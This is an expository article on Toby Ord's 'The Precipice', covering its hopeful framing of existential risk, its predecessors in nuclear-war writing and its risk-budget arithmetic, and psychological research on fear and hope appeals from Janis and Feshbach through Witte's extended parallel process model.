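# Hopeful Framing of Existential Risk: Toby Ord's Existential Security Narrative and the Evidence on Hope and Fear

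## Background: a book about catastrophe written in a hopeful tone

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a book by the Australian philosopher Toby Ord about the danger that humanity will destroy itself. It came out in the United Kingdom on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, but he also spends a good part of the book on how well things could go if humanity avoids one. Earlier writers on nuclear war had also warned of human extinction, mostly in a darker tone.

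When *The Precipice* appeared, Ord was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. He had become known for his work on the ethics of global poverty. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he later co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. He wrote the book for general readers. Its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews estimated that the main text fills only about 250 of the 480 pages, with notes and appendices making up the rest.

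### What Ord argues

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. This definition covers more than extinction but excludes most disasters. By potential he means all the futures humanity could still bring about, including the best ones. Extinction would leave only one future, with nobody in it. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, would leave only poor futures.

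The definition requires permanence. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but Ord does not count it because civilisation carried on. This requirement also explains Ord's apparent disagreement with the cosmologist Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation only even odds of surviving the century. Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, that Rees was counting collapses from which people might recover.

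Ord dates the dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice, from the first atomic explosion in 1945. Before then, the threats to the whole species came from nature, and he argues that the risk from these must be small. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving the threats it creates, so Ord has to rely on judgement to estimate their risks. He puts the risk over the next century at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in ten for artificial intelligence with goals at odds with human flourishing.

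In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord broke the last of these figures into an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both are informed guesses. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that a reader more sceptical of such estimates could reach a total of one in 1,000 instead of one in six.

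If the risk is roughly one in six per century, though, humanity would have about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries. Ord concludes that the Precipice will end within a few hundred years, either because humanity brings the risk down and keeps it down or because it fails. He proposes that humanity first reach safety (existential security), then think at length about what to aim for (the long reflection). In the final chapter he sketches what might follow, up to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts for trillions of years.

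Ord is optimistic in two senses that are easy to confuse. He told the Future of Life Institute that he is "really optimistic about the future we could have" if humanity survives, which is a claim about how good that future could be. Someone who thought survival very unlikely could agree with it. But he also told Lofthouse that on balance he is an optimist about humanity's future, which is closer to a forecast. This is consistent with his estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe this century, which leaves a five-in-six chance of avoiding one.

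The good future is also a premise of Ord's argument. He says he would be less concerned about existential risk if the trends of history pointed towards a dreary world with little of value in it. Cutting the hopeful passages to make the book sound more urgent would therefore weaken his case.

### Frames, fear appeals and hope appeals

A frame presents an issue in a particular light by selecting and emphasizing some aspects of it. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, a talk published the month after the book, Ord (2020) likened the risk this century to "a die roll or Russian roulette". Both comparisons give odds of one in six, but Russian roulette adds the image of a gun. "Five chances in six of getting through the century" would be a third frame for the same estimate.

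Different frames are likely to stir different feelings, and three kinds of message matter most here. The examples below are invented and all concern the same danger.

- A fear appeal tries to persuade by describing a threat, often together with a way to avert it: "A virus made in a laboratory could kill your family. Ask your representative to vote for stricter laboratory inspections."
- A hope appeal tries to persuade by presenting a good outcome as possible and reachable: "Vaccination rid the world of smallpox. With proper inspections we can put an end to laboratory leaks as well."
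- Doom-centred messaging puts the likelihood or near-certainty of catastrophe first and gives little space to good outcomes: "Sooner or later a man-made plague will get out, and hardly anyone will live through it."

Unlike the doom-centred example, the fear appeal gives people something to do and grounds for thinking that doing it will reduce the danger. Real messages usually mix these approaches. Some recent AI campaigners have called disaster nearly certain while demanding a law to stop it, and a long book can use all three approaches in one chapter.

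### The warnings Ord inherited

Ord traces worry about human extinction to a lecture by H. G. Wells around 1900, and says that nuclear weapons made the subject urgent. Of the forerunners he names, Jonathan Schell, Carl Sagan, and Bertrand Russell with Albert Einstein wrote most directly for the public.

Russell, the British philosopher, gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril" on 23 December 1954. In *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, the archivists at McMaster University describe the talk's tone as gloom and foreboding broken by guarded optimism. The response encouraged Russell to draft a statement for eminent scientists to sign, and Einstein signed it on his deathbed. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), written in grave, plain language, appeared on 9 July with eleven signatories. They reported that no expert called the worst outcome certain, only possible, and that the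 people who knew most were the gloomiest.

They also worried that the word "mankind" was too vague to frighten anyone, and that people hardly grasped the danger to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. So they described how a minority of the victims would die suddenly and most would die slowly from disease. Near the end, they spent about two sentences on the alternative, the possibility of "a new Paradise". They wanted governments to renounce war as a means of settling disputes. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at Pugwash in Nova Scotia for the first of the conferences that grew out of the manifesto.

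*The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982) first ran in *The New Yorker*, where Schell was a journalist. It opens with a long physical account of nuclear war: blast, fire, radiation sickness, and an America left to insects and grass. Schell admitted that the material was hateful to dwell on, but thought that people might escape nuclear war only by "descending into this hell in imagination now". As far as Ord knows, Schell was the first to see that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone, because it also destroys the future.

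Schell relied mainly on horror, but he distrusted it. He wrote that anyone who looks hard at nuclear war is likely to feel revulsion, then helplessness, and then decide to stop thinking about it. He had some respect for this denial, which he thought might come from a love of life. According to a reviewer in The New Republic, Schell believed that describing only the horrors was as likely to produce apathy and denial as action. In his closing pages he therefore turned to what readers could do, starting with small steps such as phoning a friend or holding a local meeting. He argued that inertia breeds despair, while action "would give us access to hope". He ended by saying he trusted that humanity would wake up in time.

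Sagan, an astronomer made famous by the television series *Cosmos*, described the danger of nuclear war in both hopeful and frightening terms within a few months. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, which they called nuclear winter. He announced the finding on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. In *The Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that everyone except "fools and madmen" knew nuclear war would be a catastrophe, then argued that it would be worse than they supposed. *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, in Smithsonian magazine, calls the scenario harrowing, but Sagan ended by telling readers that it was not yet too late and that humanity could protect itself if it chose to. On television that year, according to WNYC's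 *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War*, he compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one holding 9,000 matches and the other 7,000.

Sagan (1983) wrote soberly for the policy readers of *Foreign Affairs*. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* begins with the principle that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than ordinary ones, then discusses warhead counts, smoke and ozone chemistry.

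Ord took more from Sagan than from the others. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and Ord uses the same idea to explain why the present is so dangerous. Neither concluded that people should give up technology. Ord writes that "We should reach for the Sun" and says he is not telling a fable about hubris in which humanity does so and falls.

These earlier texts are better described as fear appeals that turn to hope near the end than as doom-centred in the sense defined above, since they all describe a way out and none calls catastrophe inevitable. Ord reversed the emphasis. He told the Future of Life Institute that the guiding idea of his book is the future of humanity and how good it could be, and he gave that future its own chapter. But he kept the threat, and readers can take away either part. The careers charity 80,000 Hours prints endorsements of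 both kinds on its page *Read the first chapter now*. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, calls the book a wake-up call, while Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, says it leaves readers hopeful. Endorsements don't show how a book affects the public, but these suggest that an experiment which shows people only a cheerful paragraph, or only a frightening one, tests something narrower than *The Precipice*.

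### Three separate questions

People who argue about how to discuss catastrophe tend to confuse three questions: whether a message is true, whether it motivates people, and what it motivates them to do.

In 1983, Sagan reported in *Foreign Affairs* that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as unproved and unlikely, and that critics also thought it unwise to frighten the public while nuclear weapons were keeping the peace. Better climate models could settle the first objection, but the second is about the effects of warning people, and critics could raise it even if everything Sagan wrote were correct. Sagan replied that the stakes were too high to let such worries affect anyone's assessment of what a nuclear war would do. The same rule should apply to hopeful accounts of the future. If a hopeful account recruited more supporters than a grim one, campaigners would have a reason to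 use it, but its success would not be evidence that it was accurate.

A message that moves people may also move them in unwelcome directions. Five years after the *Parade* article, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cited Sagan's influence in a meeting with President Reagan. But nuclear winter also threatened the case for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defences, and Smithsonian magazine recounts how the plan's supporters attacked Sagan personally. In 1984 a group of hawkish physicists and astronomers set up an institute that defended the plan in the press. A count of the people the article stirred would include both Gorbachev and these physicists, without showing how differently they reacted.

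"Moving people" can mean getting them to believe the claim, worry about it, support a policy, or act themselves, and these are only some of the possible meanings. One can happen without the others. Schell thought the strangest fact about the nuclear age was that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged the threat to their lives and did nothing about it. A reader may worry more after seeing a message and then avoid the subject, or support a treaty without ever feeling afraid. A hopeful message can also discourage action if it makes the problem seem so solvable that readers expect other people to solve it. So a finding that one message "works better" than another means little unless the researchers say which of these effects they measured and how long after people read the message.

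A forecast that humanity will reduce existential risk could help bring that about, because success depends partly on how many people try, and people who think the effort is hopeless are less likely to try. A forecast of failure could likewise make failure more likely. The effect is limited, because confidence does not change how smoke behaves in the stratosphere or how easily a virus spreads.

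## How The Precipice tells its story: safety, reflection, flourishing

Ord also thinks that predictions of failure can be self-fulfilling. In the first chapter of *The Precipice*, he calls defeatism "both unwarranted and counterproductive". He wants people to face the risks with a "positive vision of the longterm future", and he offers one in his three-phase plan of safety, reflection and flourishing. Almost everything he asks of people alive today belongs to the first phase, safety.

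### Reaching safety

Two kinds of work lead to existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The first is preserving humanity's potential by getting through the dangers of the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential by building lasting safeguards, so that later generations hardly ever come close to disaster. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord compared this to putting out fires and then installing alarms and sprinklers.

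The policies he recommended to them mostly concern the near term. The United States and Russia could renew New START, a nuclear arms treaty that was about to lapse. All companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous pathogens, as some already did. Laboratories at the highest level of biosecurity could be more open about their accidents. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from one such laboratory in Britain through a badly maintained pipe, then escaped again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back.

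His ideas for long-term protection are bolder and vaguer. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord suggested that the US Senate or the House of Lords could reserve seats for representatives of future generations. In an April 2020 talk, he wondered whether people this century could write a constitution for humanity that would keep the risk down and leave other choices open.

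Ord doesn't ask readers to drop everything else they care about. He tells those who have useful skills or are young enough to choose their path that this cause is among the noblest they could pursue. He also asks influential people to talk about extinction in public, so that the subject seems less outlandish. These requests are small compared with a plan that spans trillions of years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was deliberately cautious because it is very easy to create bad policy and he wanted the book to stand the test of time.

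Other scholars use the term "existential security" differently. The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears uses it for an approach to security policy that puts the survival of humanity first. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, who study religion and values, use it for people's feeling that their own survival is safe enough to take for granted.

### The risk budget

Ord proposes a strict "risk budget" for humanity's entire future. Each generation may use a little of it, and nobody can replenish it. He does not ask for zero risk because he thinks that would be impossible. He also told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

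The budget comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each century. If the risk is *r*₁ in the first century, *r*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ). As *n* grows, this product shrinks towards zero if the risk is the same in every century, however small it is, but approaches a limit above zero if the risks fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

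| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six, constant | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | 0% |
| One in six, falling by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Ord works through the two 1% cases in the book, and the same method gives the others. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last only 100 more centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the risks (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on) add up to 10% over all time. The chance of surviving for ever is then slightly above 90%, because each century's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. "For ever" here means until some physical limit, such as the death of the last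 stars.

The second row shows why risk must be low before a gradual decline can do much good. If humanity started with a one-in-six risk and cut it by a tenth each century, it would still probably destroy itself, and most of the danger would come in the first ten centuries.

If the risk is one in six this century and the schedule starting at 1% begins in the next, the chance of surviving for ever is 5/6 × 90.5%, or about 75%. If humanity instead spends three centuries at one in six before reaching 1%, the chance drops to about 52%. A reader can therefore accept Ord's frightening number and still think that things will probably turn out well, because the one-in-six risk applies only until humanity reduces it. There is still reason to hurry, since every further century at that level removes a sixth of the remaining chance.

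The arithmetic does not show that anyone can cut the risk from one in six to one in 100, or that later generations would keep cutting it. Ord has two reasons for thinking that a steady decline may be easier than it looks. First, some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once. An institution that watches for new dangers, for example, does not have to be founded again each century. Second, humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Both reasons are plausible, but neither has much evidence yet. Ord still sounded confident at a London conference in 2019. He said that a constant risk of one in a million per century would give humanity about a million centuries on average, and that a declining risk could do better still: "I really do think we can achieve that."

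### Reflection can wait

Once humanity is safe, it can take its time deciding what to do next. Ord told Fitch that the long reflection could last for centuries. He imagines a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. They might discuss how to govern a growing number of planets, how far people should alter their own bodies, and whether humanity should build one kind of civilisation or let many develop. Moral philosophers would play a large part. In his London talk, Ord said they had mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and knew much less about how to compare very good ones.

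The main reason to wait is that humanity may be unable to reverse some of these choices. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies pass out of reach every year, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. A thousand-year reflection would therefore lose about one part in five million of what humanity could have reached, which is trivial beside a one-in-six chance of losing everything.

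People alive today have little to do in this phase beyond leaving the big questions open. Ord thinks that starting to discuss them now would do no harm but isn't urgent. Deferring these questions makes his plan easier to support, because a Catholic, a utilitarian and a deep ecologist can agree to prevent an engineered plague even though they would describe the ideal future very differently. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people don't yet need to discover what goodness is, only to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst.

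Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers in Wiblin and colleagues, asked whether the long reflection might end up looking like ordinary politics, with all its tribalism. Ord agreed that present-day political debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He thinks the reflection should reach conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later. If people's values turn out to be irreconcilable, he would settle for the best compromise available.

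### What flourishing would look like

For the last phase, Ord describes how long humanity could last, how far it could spread and how good life could become. A typical species survives for about a million years, but the horseshoe crab has existed for 450 million, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. In his April 2020 talk, Ord said that travellers who could cover seven light years at a time could reach almost every star in the galaxy by settling at each stop and setting out again.

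The quality of life is harder to put into numbers. Ord lists malaria, dementia, racism and torture among the things humanity could end with enough time, and calls a world without agony and injustice "just a lower bound". To suggest how much better life might be, he asks readers to think of the best moments of their lives. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would give up hundreds or perhaps thousands of his typical moments for more of his peak ones, and that he knows of no fundamental reason people couldn't spend far more of their lives at such peaks.

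This phase requires no practical action from the reader's generation, and hardly any of them can expect to see it. Ord describes it to show them what they would be protecting.

### A ledge, an adolescent and a single agent

The Precipice takes its title from an image of human history as a journey through the wilderness. Ord writes that in the middle of the twentieth century the travellers came through a high mountain pass and found that the only way on was "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice". The passage dwells on vertigo and the fall. When he used the image in his talk a month after publication, Ord added that the travellers can see "more fertile and beautiful lands" in the distance, which gives them a reason to keep walking.

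Ord told Fitch that he thinks of the precipice as a dangerous stretch to get across, not a cliff edge to step back from. Stepping back would mean giving up technology, and he believes that without it natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would eventually destroy humanity. But in the book's introduction, he says that humanity can "pull back from the precipice", which sounds more like retreat.

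The ledge is also an odd picture of a danger that humanity has made for itself, because mountains crumble whether or not the people crossing them are foolish. Ord makes up for this by comparing humanity to an adolescent, which makes its short-sightedness easy to recognise and fairly easy to forgive. If a species' million years were an 80-year human life, humanity would be 16, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". On that scale, Ord said in the talk, an election cycle lasts about four hours, and visionaries who think three elections ahead are thinking half a day ahead.

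The comparison is also reassuring, perhaps more than it should be, because most 16-year-olds grow up, as readers are well aware, while nobody knows what proportion of technological species survive to maturity. Ord opens the chapter with a passage that better reflects this uncertainty, in which Carl Sagan imagines many civilisations reaching this point, some of which get through while others perish.

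Ord also treats humanity as a single agent. He calls this taking "the perspective of humanity", which means asking what everyone, past, present and future, would do if they could act together. He assesses humanity as one might assess a person, and finds it impatient and imprudent. For a single agent, the three phases are little more than common sense, since they amount to getting out of danger, deciding what it wants, and then doing it.

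Ord uses the same device in one of the most hopeful sentences in the introduction, where he writes that survival is "a choice humanity will make". Shortly before it, he describes a near-disaster whose outcome humanity did not choose. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped depth charges around a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. Its captain, thinking war might already have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their consent would have been enough to launch. This one happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts this down to "the purest luck", and says that people can't rely on luck for ever.

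So "humanity can choose" covers two claims. Ord has a strong case for the first, that human actions cause the greatest risks and different actions would reduce them. The second is that billions of people and nearly 200 governments can act together well enough to reduce those risks. Psychologists call this kind of belief collective efficacy, and it is much harder to justify. Ord knows that humanity doesn't yet act as a single agent. He told the Future of Life Institute that the problem wouldn't be very hard in a "single player game". In the real world, if one country holds off from a dangerous technology, others may go ahead with it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that people take the perspective of humanity too rarely, but that they certainly shouldn't take it all the time.

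Ord says plainly that humanity lacks maturity and foresight, but he tells its story as a coming-of-age story, where the hero can still learn. Because so much of the book is about power outgrowing wisdom, readers might expect a story like that of Icarus. At the end of the introduction, Ord rejects both that kind of morality tale about hubris and any "inevitable arc of history" that ends in destruction.

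Ord then gives readers a part in the story. He writes that the Precipice gives the present "immense meaning" and that schoolchildren will study this period if humanity survives. He hopes his generation will live to tell its grandchildren that it "did not stand by". A reader moved by this probably feels something closer to pride or duty than to fear.

### Where the optimism comes from

Fitch asked Ord to explain the premise that "In optimism lies urgency". Ord replied that people often ask how he copes with such a depressing subject, but that the work gives him "a profound sense of optimism" because it lets him glimpse how much humanity could achieve. This optimism about how good the future could be does support urgency. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the value of what it would destroy, so a better future makes the same risk worse. Optimism about the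 odds, by contrast, reduces urgency, because someone who was sure that humanity would survive whatever anyone did would have no reason to hurry.

Optimism about the later phases also adds to the urgency. If the risk stayed at one in six per century for ever, removing it for this century alone would lengthen humanity's expected future by just one century. If humanity then went on to reach safety and last a billion years, removing this century's risk would add more than a hundred million years to that expected future. Koehler and Wiblin put a version of this argument to Ord in the interview by Wiblin and colleagues. He thought it could well be right, but said it wasn't central to his book.

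None of this shows that humanity will make it. Ord believes it probably will, "because we will rise to" the challenges, but he needs other reasons to support that belief. He infers that human action can deal with the risks because humans create them. That is a good argument that success is possible, but not that it is likely.

He also points to past progress. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 in 20 people lived on the equivalent of less than two dollars a day, compared with one in ten now. One in ten could read and write, compared with more than eight in ten today. Life expectancy, which had stayed between 20 and 30 years since the invention of farming, has reached 72. People have predicted the end of progress for centuries and have usually been wrong, so Ord thinks pessimists should have to explain why it would stop now. But he expects progress to continue on the condition that humanity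 can avoid catastrophe. The record is therefore stronger evidence for his hopes about the quality of the future than for his forecast that humanity will survive. The technologies that helped make people richer also created most of the risks he writes about.

Ord's argument about moral change bears most directly on the forecast. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the case for protecting humanity's future is strong and that few people have heard it. Environmentalism and animal welfare moved from the margins to the centre of everyday morality within a few decades in the twentieth century. By his recollection, almost every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the start of the environmental movement.

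Koehler said that these examples made her more worried. She pointed out that more people care about factory farming and climate change than before, yet both problems are still getting worse. Ord answered that Britain had improved its standards for farm animals and gone some time the previous summer without burning any coal. He also guessed that the proportion of vegetarians had been rising, but Koehler told him it had stayed oddly flat. In the end, Ord said his examples get "halfway to the argument". They show that a new moral idea can spread within a generation, but leave open whether people will then act on it.

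That assessment seems fair, and another of his examples supports it. In 1997 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. Koehler first heard of it in his book, though her job was to think about such things.

### Existential hope

Five years before *The Precipice*, Ord helped coin a term for events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) set out to fix a problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life. Bostrom and Owen Cotton-Barratt were both Ord's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

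Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems like an existential catastrophe, but if people did escape, a definition that requires permanent loss would not cover it. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if people later escape.

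If people escape from the regime, expected value shoots up again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called this opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. They thought at least one had probably already happened on Earth, the origin of life. Existential hope is the chance that a eucatastrophe will happen.

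Hope in this sense is a probability and doesn't depend on anyone feeling hopeful. But the authors did consider how their terms would sound. In the comments on his post about the paper, *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt explained that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe". Someone had pointed out that most people would see "catastrophe" in the word and assume it meant something bad. Another commenter complained that "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of existential despair, and suggested "astronomical benefits" instead.

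Cotton-Barratt and Ord described two strategies that people were already following. Some try to identify and avert particular threats, which reduces existential risk. Others try to steer towards a world well prepared for whatever comes, which increases existential hope. Ord makes much the same distinction in *The Precipice* between preserving humanity's potential and protecting it.

Whether reaching existential security would be a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it was beforehand. For someone who gave humanity a 1% chance of reaching it, success would multiply the expected value of the future many times over. Ord thinks humanity will probably succeed, so by his estimate success would less than double that value, and the language of miraculous rescue suits a pessimist better. In the book, Ord returned to defining catastrophe by the loss of potential. He told Wiblin and colleagues that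 potential, in his sense, "only ever gets smaller".

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the eucatastrophe a "natural inverse" of existential catastrophe and considers how useful the idea is. Outside philosophy, "existential hope" soon came to mean something closer to a mood. The Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) opens by observing that people see the potential for disaster more easily than the potential for triumph, then argues that they should be more excited than ever about the future. According to the notes for Foresight Institute's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a podcast episode with Ord, the institute's chief executive, Allison Duettmann, founded a website named after the term.

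### What Ord believes and what he chose to show

Ord presents his optimism as sincere, saying in the introduction that it is "core to my motivation in writing". He still had to decide how much of it to include in the book and in what form, and he has been open about several of these decisions.

Ord writes that he was "ruthless" in cutting jargon, needless technical detail and defensive academic qualifications. He put technical detail and qualifications in the notes and appendices for readers who want them, so he will seem more certain to people who read only the main text. He also says he made sure to present the key points even when they cut against his narrative.

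The good futures Ord describes in the book are more conservative than his own expectations. He imagines humanity saving the Earth's living things from an ageing Sun, perhaps by taking them to other planets. Wiblin remarked that he could hardly imagine a more conservative vision. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that descriptions of a shockingly different future repel many people, who then assume that the whole argument depends on the strange parts. He wanted readers to see a world they could recognise as good, with better art, happier lives and richer friendships. He told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks humanity will develop into something other than *Homo sapiens*, but that he didn't want this to distract readers who aren't used to such ideas. The omission doesn't affect his case for avoiding extinction, but it could matter to a reader who supports the plan because the future in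 the book looks familiar.

Ord was also selective about arguments. Writers on existential risk had often multiplied a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, such as 10³⁰. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that this had always struck him as "a bit like a trick", and that people in the humanities found it alarming. In the book he gives several reasons to care, including the harm to people alive at the time and a debt to the past. Some 10,000 generations have passed on what they knew, and a catastrophe now would make the present generation the first to fail to do so.

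Ord modeled his style on two writers who had warned about nuclear war, Jonathan Schell and Sagan. In the April 2020 talk, he praised Schell for combining precise distinctions with writing meant to shake his readers. He admired Sagan for beautiful sentences that are also scientifically exact.

After the London talk in 2019, the interviewer Nathan Labenz told Ord he had noticed "a striking amount of emotional language for a philosopher" and asked how far the project was an attempt to find an appeal everyone could accept. Ord said he had looked for framings that make the case seem natural and obvious rather than geeky or mathematical. He had wanted people from different traditions to find the central idea compelling, but had used only arguments he found compelling himself.

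## What theories of fear and hope predict

Psychologists have studied how people react to warnings since the early 1950s, mostly by warning them about tooth decay, smoking or infection and then asking what they intend to do. Their theories differ on what fear does, but most predict that a warning's effect depends on whether people believe they can escape the danger.

### Fear without relief

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 Connecticut high-school students. According to William Allen's summary, *Attitude and Opinion Change*, three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same facts and advice. The strongest version emphasized pain, disease and bodily damage, the middle one described the same dangers matter-of-factly, and the mildest hardly mentioned them. A fourth group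 served as a control.

All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students rated the strongest version the most interesting but also disliked it most. A week later, the students who had heard it had not significantly changed how they looked after their teeth, while those who had heard the mildest version followed its advice most closely. That group was also the least swayed when the researchers presented arguments against the lecture.

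Janis and Feshbach thought the strong version aroused more fear than its advice could relieve, so students ignored or played down the danger, a reaction called defensive avoidance. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) lists two other reactions they identified: losing attention and turning against the speaker. Schell later noticed much the same avoidance in how people responded to nuclear war.

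Shen and Dillard (2014) explain in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* that in the drive model, which Janis helped to develop, fear works like thirst. People do whatever reduces it, and the relief makes them more likely to do it again. After a frightening lecture on dental care, they will brush their teeth if that makes them feel safe, but they will forget the lecture if only forgetting helps.

In 1967 Janis proposed that moderate fear should persuade best, because people ignore a mild warning and react defensively to a terrifying one. He allowed the best level of fear to vary between people and situations, which makes the idea hard to refute. If studies find that more fear keeps persuading more people, a defender can reply that none of the messages were frightening enough to pass the best level.

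Shen and Dillard argue that most experiments don't properly test the drive model, because they compare people who are more and less frightened, whereas the model describes one person's fear rising and then falling. They reanalysed an experiment on flu vaccination that had measured students' fear before the message, after the threat and after the advice. A rise followed by a fall predicted a more favourable attitude to getting vaccinated, as the model implies. But the peak level of fear separately predicted how much students' intentions changed, so relief did not fully explain the message's effect.

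### Controlling the danger or the fear

Several researchers reproduced Janis and Feshbach's result, according to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, but others soon found that strong fear appeals worked better than weak ones. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, offered a clue to the disagreement. Frightening people about tetanus improved their attitudes to vaccination and strengthened their intention to get a shot, but the level of fear didn't affect whether they got one. People who received a specific plan were more likely to get the shot, although they needed to feel at least some fear.

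Howard Leventhal later proposed that a warning sets off two processes at once: danger control, in which people look for ways to deal with the threat, and fear control, in which they try to feel better. Someone who finds a lump can book an appointment to address the danger, or turn up the television to distract themselves from the fear. The two processes can interfere with each other.

Leventhal did not specify when each process dominates, so his model fits any result of a fear-appeal experiment but cannot predict which result to expect. For this reason, Boster and Mongeau (1984) called it unfalsifiable in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*.

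### Rogers: what a warning needs

The psychologist Ronald Rogers was more definite. His protection motivation theory, published in 1975, says that people must believe three things: that the outcome would be bad, that it is likely if they do nothing, and that a response would work. These beliefs multiply:

motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

If the severity of a threat, its probability or the effectiveness of the remedy is zero, the motivation to act is also zero. A warning of certain death with no remedy should therefore motivate people no more than a warning about a disease that doesn't exist.

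Rogers soon added self-efficacy. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 student smokers made-up essays with different claims about how likely and serious the harms of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to control the habit. Students who believed they could control their smoking were more likely to intend to quit. This belief also changed how much the likelihood of harm and the effectiveness of quitting influenced their intentions.

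The revised protection motivation theory also includes the rewards of carrying on as before and the drawbacks of changing. Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021) explain in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* that fear now has only an indirect role, by making the threat seem more severe. People who manage their feelings instead of the danger may turn to avoidance, denial, fatalism or wishful thinking. When people feel unable to protect themselves, a stronger threat can entrench the risky behaviour.

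The theory has a mixed record even on its simpler predictions. Haag and colleagues reviewed 67 papers that applied it to computer security. Most of the empirical papers supported it at least in part, but in five, people who felt more vulnerable were significantly less motivated to protect themselves.

### Witte: threat first, then efficacy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model, which she set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). She kept Leventhal's two processes and used the beliefs Rogers had identified to predict which process would dominate.

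People first appraise the threat, asking how bad it is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. If it seems serious, they become frightened enough to appraise their efficacy, asking whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the threat seems low, people ignore the message, however easy the remedy.
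- If the threat seems high and efficacy seems higher, they control the danger. They might start wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer.
- If the threat seems high and efficacy seems lower, they control their fear. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the message is trying to manipulate them.

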